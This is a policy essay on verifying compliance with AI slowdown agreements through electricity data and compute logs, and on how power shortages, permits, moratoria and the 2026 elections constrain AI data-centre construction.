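If companies or governments agreed to slow AI development, each would want evidence that the others were complying. In a forum post, backslashN argues that Kaplan's figure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers share better algorithms openly, assuming inspectors watched every cluster large enough to use them. If a capable model needs less computing, inspectors would have more clusters to watch. Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may still require large runs. Neither of them knows how much computing those abilities take.

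Power data is an attractive way to track computing power because large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show buildings, substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines, often well before the chips arrive. Grid records can show how much electricity a site draws. A site drawing a steady 100 MW uses 97 GWh in about 40 days, and a one-gigawatt campus uses the same amount in about four.

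If regulators know which chips a site holds, they can use its electricity use to set a rough upper limit on the computing done there. Neither electricity use nor images can show what the computing was for, and a smaller data centre looks much like any other. Utilities may also have no record of the electricity used by sites with their own generators.

The pattern of power demand offers some help in distinguishing training from serving users, since pretraining makes a site's power use swing more abruptly. But reinforcement learning uses most of its energy to generate text, so it may be hard to distinguish from a chatbot serving users in meter readings. The pattern will probably become less informative as developers shift more of their training to reinforcement learning.

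Some slowdowns in AI development wouldn't change a site's power use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes moving chips from improving models to other work. In its example, research on capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a slowdown. With one, research on capabilities takes 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent. If the chips stay equally busy, the company uses the same amount of electricity in both cases, and an observer with perfect power data couldn't detect the slowdown.

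Their plan relies on logs instead. Each company would record all its chip-hours in a database, with details such as the type of work, the user, the chip and the model, and would publish totals by purpose. Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but think more auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

The logs also need an agreed definition of capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, which would make total electricity use a reasonable check. They prefer a narrower rule because it leaves companies free to spend computing on safety and to keep serving the public. Electricity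 meters are less useful under that rule because they don't separate permitted from restricted work.

Meters could still help auditors find missing entries. If a site's logs list 10 million H100-hours, the site should have used about 14 GWh. If it used 28 GWh, either the logs leave out a lot of work or the site has many idle machines. Electricity records can reveal only large omissions, because the two measurements of H100 power in the earlier training example differ by about 13 percent even with cooling included, which is twice the error Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

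### Confidential or public reports

Confidentiality is less of a drawback for enforcing thresholds than for informing customers, because the regulator is the one who has to act on the reports. A developer can give the regulator the operation count, chip type and energy use of a recent run without disclosing them to rivals. The EU already works this way. The AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, extends confidentiality to trade secrets in the documents that providers of systemic-risk models supply.

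The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the regulator to read the figures and act on them. An independent evaluator can reduce that problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a test of this approach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw internal data, and Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". But METR published its main conclusions freely and disclosed which important evidence it had to leave out.

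That arrangement would suit a compute threshold better than it suited METR's question. METR had to interpret ambiguous evidence that readers couldn't weigh for themselves. An auditor checking a threshold could publish whether the model was above or below 10²⁶ operations, and readers would need little of the evidence behind it. California may soon have auditors who could do this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes new laws that set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. It also recommends outside verification at every stage of training, but this is not yet law.

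Security is a separate reason for caution, because a hostile government could use detailed, current power data for a named site to learn where and when the most valuable training is taking place. This argument is weaker for yearly totals, since the largest sites are visible from space and their owners often announce their capacity. It is strongest for second-by-second readings, which grid operators need but the public doesn't.

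An international agreement would need more than confidential reports to national regulators, since no government would rely solely on a rival's assurance that the rival's companies had complied. Inspectors from both sides could examine the records under confidentiality rules, which would reveal less than publishing them.

Companies can also change their minds about what must stay secret. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share pretraining loss, yet OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

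It would probably be best for developers to give regulators the operation count, chip type, number format and metered energy of each large run soon after it ends. The public would get two yearly energy totals, one for development and one for serving users. Regulators could then apply the computing threshold directly instead of guessing the operation count from electricity use.

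## Whether shortages of power and public opposition slow AI development

Agreements to slow AI development are still only proposals, but power shortages are already delaying some companies' data centres, and many American towns don't want new ones. If these constraints slow the whole industry, they may affect the pace of AI more than any existing law. Environmental reports could strengthen or weaken these constraints, since officials and residents would use the figures to decide what companies may build.

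### Grid connections and generation

A company can open an AI data centre within a year, but the new power plants and lines to supply it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. Much of the wait is for approval. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that in 2024 a large American power project took a median of 30 months to get its grid connection approved, and another 35 months to start operating. They partly blame the many small renewable projects that now go through an approval process designed for fewer, larger plants.

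Data centres have to queue for grid connections. In New York alone, large electricity users with a combined demand of more than 12 GW are seeking them. The University of Houston notes that utilities increasingly require the biggest cloud companies to bring their own power supply, or a firm contract for one, before connecting.

NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. That figure combines projects that will open a few months late with projects that will never open, so it is a poor measure of how much capacity the country will lose. Construction spending was also running at nearly four times the previous year's pace. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five campuses of a gigawatt or more should open this year, each run by a different company.

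Announced capacity is still far greater than operating capacity. Epoch AI found in April that OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

### Turbines and transformers

Companies that can't wait for the grid often install gas turbines, but those are scarce too. A new turbine design takes seven to ten years to develop, so new manufacturers can't start from nothing and add supply quickly. Buyers have turned to lesser-known suppliers. TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises a talk show's interview with the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that at least twelve manufacturers have won orders of more than 400 MW for American data centres. One of them, Doosan of South Korea, is supplying about 2 GW to xAI. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that the turbine shortage is less severe than the order books of the two best-known makers, GE Vernova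 and Siemens Energy, imply.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for transmission and use, may be harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average wait for a large one in North America at more than two years, and the longest waits at five. Before the pandemic, the wait was one year. NYU DRI puts the current wait at four to five years, which probably applies to the largest units rather than typical ones. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and China is the biggest producer of this kind of equipment, so tariffs or a trade dispute could lengthen the wait.

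### Water and air permits

Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex in the New Mexico desert near the Mexican border. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has challenged the state's permits for wells that would supply the complex with millions of gallons of water, arguing that officials ignored public notice rules. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) describes similar disputes that have brought together conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists.

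Generating power from gas on site lets a company avoid the grid queue but brings it under air-pollution law. xAI used turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). University of Tennessee researchers then found that nitrogen dioxide levels had spiked in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods, and the NAACP has sued over the turbines in Southaven.

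It is hard to tell how long permit disputes delay data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about 24 months to start operating, but they count only from when the developer has all its major permits. They also assume a fairly favourable state, such as Texas. A developer facing a lawsuit over wells or turbines could wait much longer than that.

### Bans and the November elections

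On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order applies to new projects that need more than 50 MW (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*) and lasts one year (Hale, 2026, *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*). The average site in the Harvard study drew only about 23 MW, so the order would exempt many ordinary data centres while pausing most new AI campuses. State lawmakers wanted stricter rules, and by early December a bill was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

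Lawmakers in fourteen states have introduced restrictions on new data centres. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Cities and counties have acted faster. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

Voters then backed tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Less than a week after the election, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its pause until June 2027. The ballot measures were held in places where data centres were already controversial enough to reach the ballot, so the results don't show that 98 percent of American communities would vote the same way.

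The elections for governor may matter more. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 32 of the 34 winners in races the Associated Press had called support stronger data center regulation or restrictions, and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Democrats also took control of Congress, though President Trump could block a federal crackdown. Experts interviewed in *Voters’ data center backlash puts cities in the spotlight, experts say* (Lawrence, 2026) expected new state rules and tougher demands from local officials.

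Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, and Reuters listed a possible slowdown in data-centre construction among the reasons, along with doubts about financing and returns. But "stronger regulation" can mean anything from water metering to a ban, and most of the new governors don't take office until January, so the election has changed expectations much more than the law.

### How much of the cost is electricity

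A company's response to a power shortage depends on what electricity is worth to it. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, which costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The model assumes average use of 71 percent, a PUE of 1.14 and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

> electricity used = 1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,090 GWh a year
>
> electricity cost = 7,090 GWh × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion a year

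Electricity is therefore about 7 percent of the total cost. Most of the rest pays for servers and networks. Electricity's share would be under 5 percent if the company replaced its chips every three years and about 8 percent if it kept them for seven.

| Change | Effect on the year's cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | Adds $0.59 billion (7%) |
| Electricity price triples | Adds $1.18 billion (14%) |
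| Carbon charge of $100 a tonne, on a grid at 0.4 kg per kWh | Adds $0.28 billion (3%) |
| Finished site waits a month for power | Wastes up to $0.66 billion (8%) |

One idle month can cost more than a year's electricity. The last row is an upper limit, because companies usually receive the chips at the end of construction and may be able to postpone delivery.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reach a similar result with a model of a 100 MW site worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million. By those figures, a company should be willing to pay about 2.2 times the normal price for electricity to open a year earlier. The comparison is approximate, partly because the model gives an odd pattern of delay costs, with the first six months costing $353 million and the next six only $190 million. The model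 also assumes that customers pay $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200. At a lower price, delays would cost less and electricity would matter more.

Households and most factories can't pay double for electricity without hardship, so AI companies can outbid them when power is short. Wholesale prices rose 76 percent in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data-centre construction. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead, and Ostrovsky points out that several states with many data centres had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Whatever the cause, fear of higher bills helped to make data centres an election issue.

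### Whether power limits the whole industry

Epoch AI's view has shifted. In 2024 its researchers concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that power was the constraint "likely to bind first", though they still thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 2,000 times California's threshold, would be possible by 2030. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expected longer lead times to slow the growth of compute. Three months later Ho and three colleagues argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In July 2026 Ostrovsky answered "Probably" to the question of whether American power supply would keep up.

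Part of the reasoning is that anyone who can afford the chips can afford the power, including on-site gas at a premium. Data centres could also use less power at busy times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent at the right times. That would mean shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, or cutting power by 25 percent, as Oracle's trial did, for about 88 hours. Operators have yet to do this on a large scale, and they would lose revenue or training time during the cuts.

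Developers could also spread a training run over several sites. A frontier run might need 10 GW by 2030, while the largest American power plant produces about 7 GW. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disagree in two publications. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* makes a similar claim about AI progress as a whole.

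Some of this disagreement is about price and time. Epoch AI is right that companies can pay for power but, as CSIS points out, paying doesn't always get it quickly. High prices eventually bring new supply. Works in Progress, an online magazine, describes how Texas's peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, in a market where developers decide what to build based on prices. That growth took nearly five years, which is too long for a company that needs power next spring.

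The growth figures support Epoch AI so far. According to its *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold a year), while its computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). The difference implies that computing per watt improves by roughly 40 percent a year, the same rate Epoch AI estimates for chips. Even if the power supply stopped growing, companies that kept replacing their chips could still add computing at about that rate. These figures describe the richest companies' data centres, though, and the trends include sites that won't open until 2028.

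Industry forecasts don't look out of reach either. In July 2025 Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. The world had about 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025. If three-quarters of that was in the United States, which is roughly the American share of large AI clusters, US capacity would have to grow to a little over twice its size in two or three years.

Companies may run short of computing, and the cause could be a lack of chips or money as easily as a lack of power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI also found that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders lose confidence, a lack of money could slow construction before a lack of electricity does.

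### How scarcity changes what companies build

A shortage of power gives companies a reason to get more out of each watt. CSIS's second paper proposes measuring progress in tokens per joule, and there are signs of rapid improvement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips move data faster, which matters a great deal for agents. It's unclear how much of this improvement is due to scarce power, since companies would want faster chips even if electricity were unlimited. Better algorithms also get more out of each watt, as Kaplan's figures on Claude's training suggest.

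Scarcity can also lead companies to move projects. American Experiment's *Boom or bust?* cites a state legislator's claim that Amazon dropped several projects in Minnesota after the state passed restrictions. American Experiment campaigns against such restrictions, and one legislator's account doesn't establish Amazon's reasons, but companies clearly can build in another state.

Moving abroad is harder, but the differences between countries are small enough that delays can change their ranking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of ten countries for the value of a data centre, behind the United Arab Emirates. An extra year's delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India too. They also estimate that a prolonged war with Iran would push the Emirates down to sixth. Germany comes last because a project there takes 42 months to start operating. Moving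 to Finland would probably lower a company's emissions, while moving to India's coal-heavy grid would raise them. Without regional figures, the company's customers might not notice either change.

China didn't take part in that ranking, but it has plenty of electricity. Rui Ma, an analyst who toured Chinese AI sites, said people there considered power a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Plentiful power hasn't put China ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Two sites may not be representative of their countries, but the comparison fits the common view that China lacks advanced chips rather than power.

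When computing is scarce, a company has to choose between research and customers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that AI power was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a company with that split had to double its service without more power, it would have to halve the power for training and experiments combined. Strong demand could therefore slow research even while the company grew. Companies can also protect research by cutting services. FutureParty, a newsletter, reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its Sora video service to free up computing and that Anthropic was rationing customers.

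Companies that already have power gain the most from shortages and public opposition. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing. A construction ban leaves its existing sites running and makes them more valuable, while a new competitor has to find a turbine supplier, a willing town and a place in the queue for a grid connection. If utilities require customers to bring their own power, only a handful of companies may be able to afford it.

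### Shortages as a brake on dangerous AI

People who think AI is advancing too fast have some reason to welcome power shortages and public opposition. Delays in connecting to the grid don't require a treaty, and they can give governments more time to write rules. A developer can't avoid these delays by relabelling capabilities research as something else, which is a risk with rules that limit only some kinds of work.

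A shortage slows harmless and dangerous projects alike. New York's order treats a data centre for streaming films the same as one for training a model that could help attackers break into a power station. The order also doesn't affect existing sites, and a 100 MW site can finish a frontier training run in about six weeks. A ban on new construction would do little to stop a company from training a model as capable as today's, though it would limit how many experiments the company could run and how many customers it could serve.

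The company or country with the loosest rules may also gain an advantage. xAI got its first large site running quickly by installing turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, while a more careful competitor would have waited. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about the same thing between countries, because they think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and therefore to cause a catastrophic accident. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) likewise argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China's government. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

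Competition with China is a weaker reason to build faster than it sounds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground relative to other countries without speeding up construction overall. As long as China is short of advanced chips, a delay of a few months in Ohio won't give it the lead. The better objection to relying on shortages to slow AI is that they slow development regardless of how dangerous it is, and this objection doesn't depend on China.

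Some people in the industry want to slow development on purpose. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

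A wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than many grid delays, and it would apply to a developer whose model had just become much stronger, when testing is most useful, rather than to whoever is in the queue for power. The plan would be difficult to carry out because officials would have to decide which models count as much stronger and which training is too risky. David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established companies would get rules that protect them from competitors. That is a fair concern, but a power shortage also protects established companies, without any testing of their models.

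In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue that governments still need to hold the companies that build data centres accountable, even when they impose a moratorium. A moratorium gives a state time to do that, but achieves little if the state writes no rules while it lasts.

### Whether environmental reports would tighten or loosen the limits

Better figures could help opponents. A resident who knows how much water a site will draw in August can make a stronger case at a permit hearing than one who has only a newspaper's estimate. Officials could then refuse the permit or make the developer pay for a new well. David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, is considering rules requiring developers to disclose more about their water and energy use. He may combine them with a requirement for community support, which would give people the power to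 act on the figures.

However, opponents won nearly all of November's ballot measures even though most sites published few such figures or none. Secrecy may even have helped them, because people often assume the worst when a company or a city refuses to answer, as The Dalles did when asked how much water Google used.

Some in the industry therefore expect openness to help. In *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026), an expert interviewed at a conference in Boston says that making owners pay their own utility costs and limiting their use of clean water would ease local concerns and benefit developers. Residents would need the meter readings to check whether owners were keeping to such terms. Two days after the elections, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules". The Data Center Coalition, a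 trade group, told ABC News that developers must keep trying to build trust.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. A government could add public reporting to those conditions. Delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site $543 million a year, or about $1.5 million a day. The Energy Information Administration expects its proposed survey form to cost about $830 to fill in. Even if full reporting cost a thousand times as much, about $830,000, an owner would save money if it brought the opening forward by a single day.

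Officials decide on a permit before the site has used any electricity or water, so they need the developer to forecast its use, including on the peak day. Annual reports would then show whether the forecast was accurate. A company could cite a record of accurate forecasts when it applies to build in another town, but a bad record would bring more opposition. Reporting could therefore speed up some developers and slow down others, with no clear effect on the industry as a whole.

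Energy figures in a system card would do little to slow or speed AI development, because companies publish the card when they release the model, long after the data center where they trained it received its permits. Supporters of model-level reporting therefore have little reason to hope that it will slow AI, nor do developers have much reason to fear this.

Nobody has measured how site reporting affects approvals. Wisconsin could provide a first test if Crowley's disclosure rules become law without a moratorium. Researchers could then compare how approval times and refusals changed there with how they changed over the same period in similar states without such rules.
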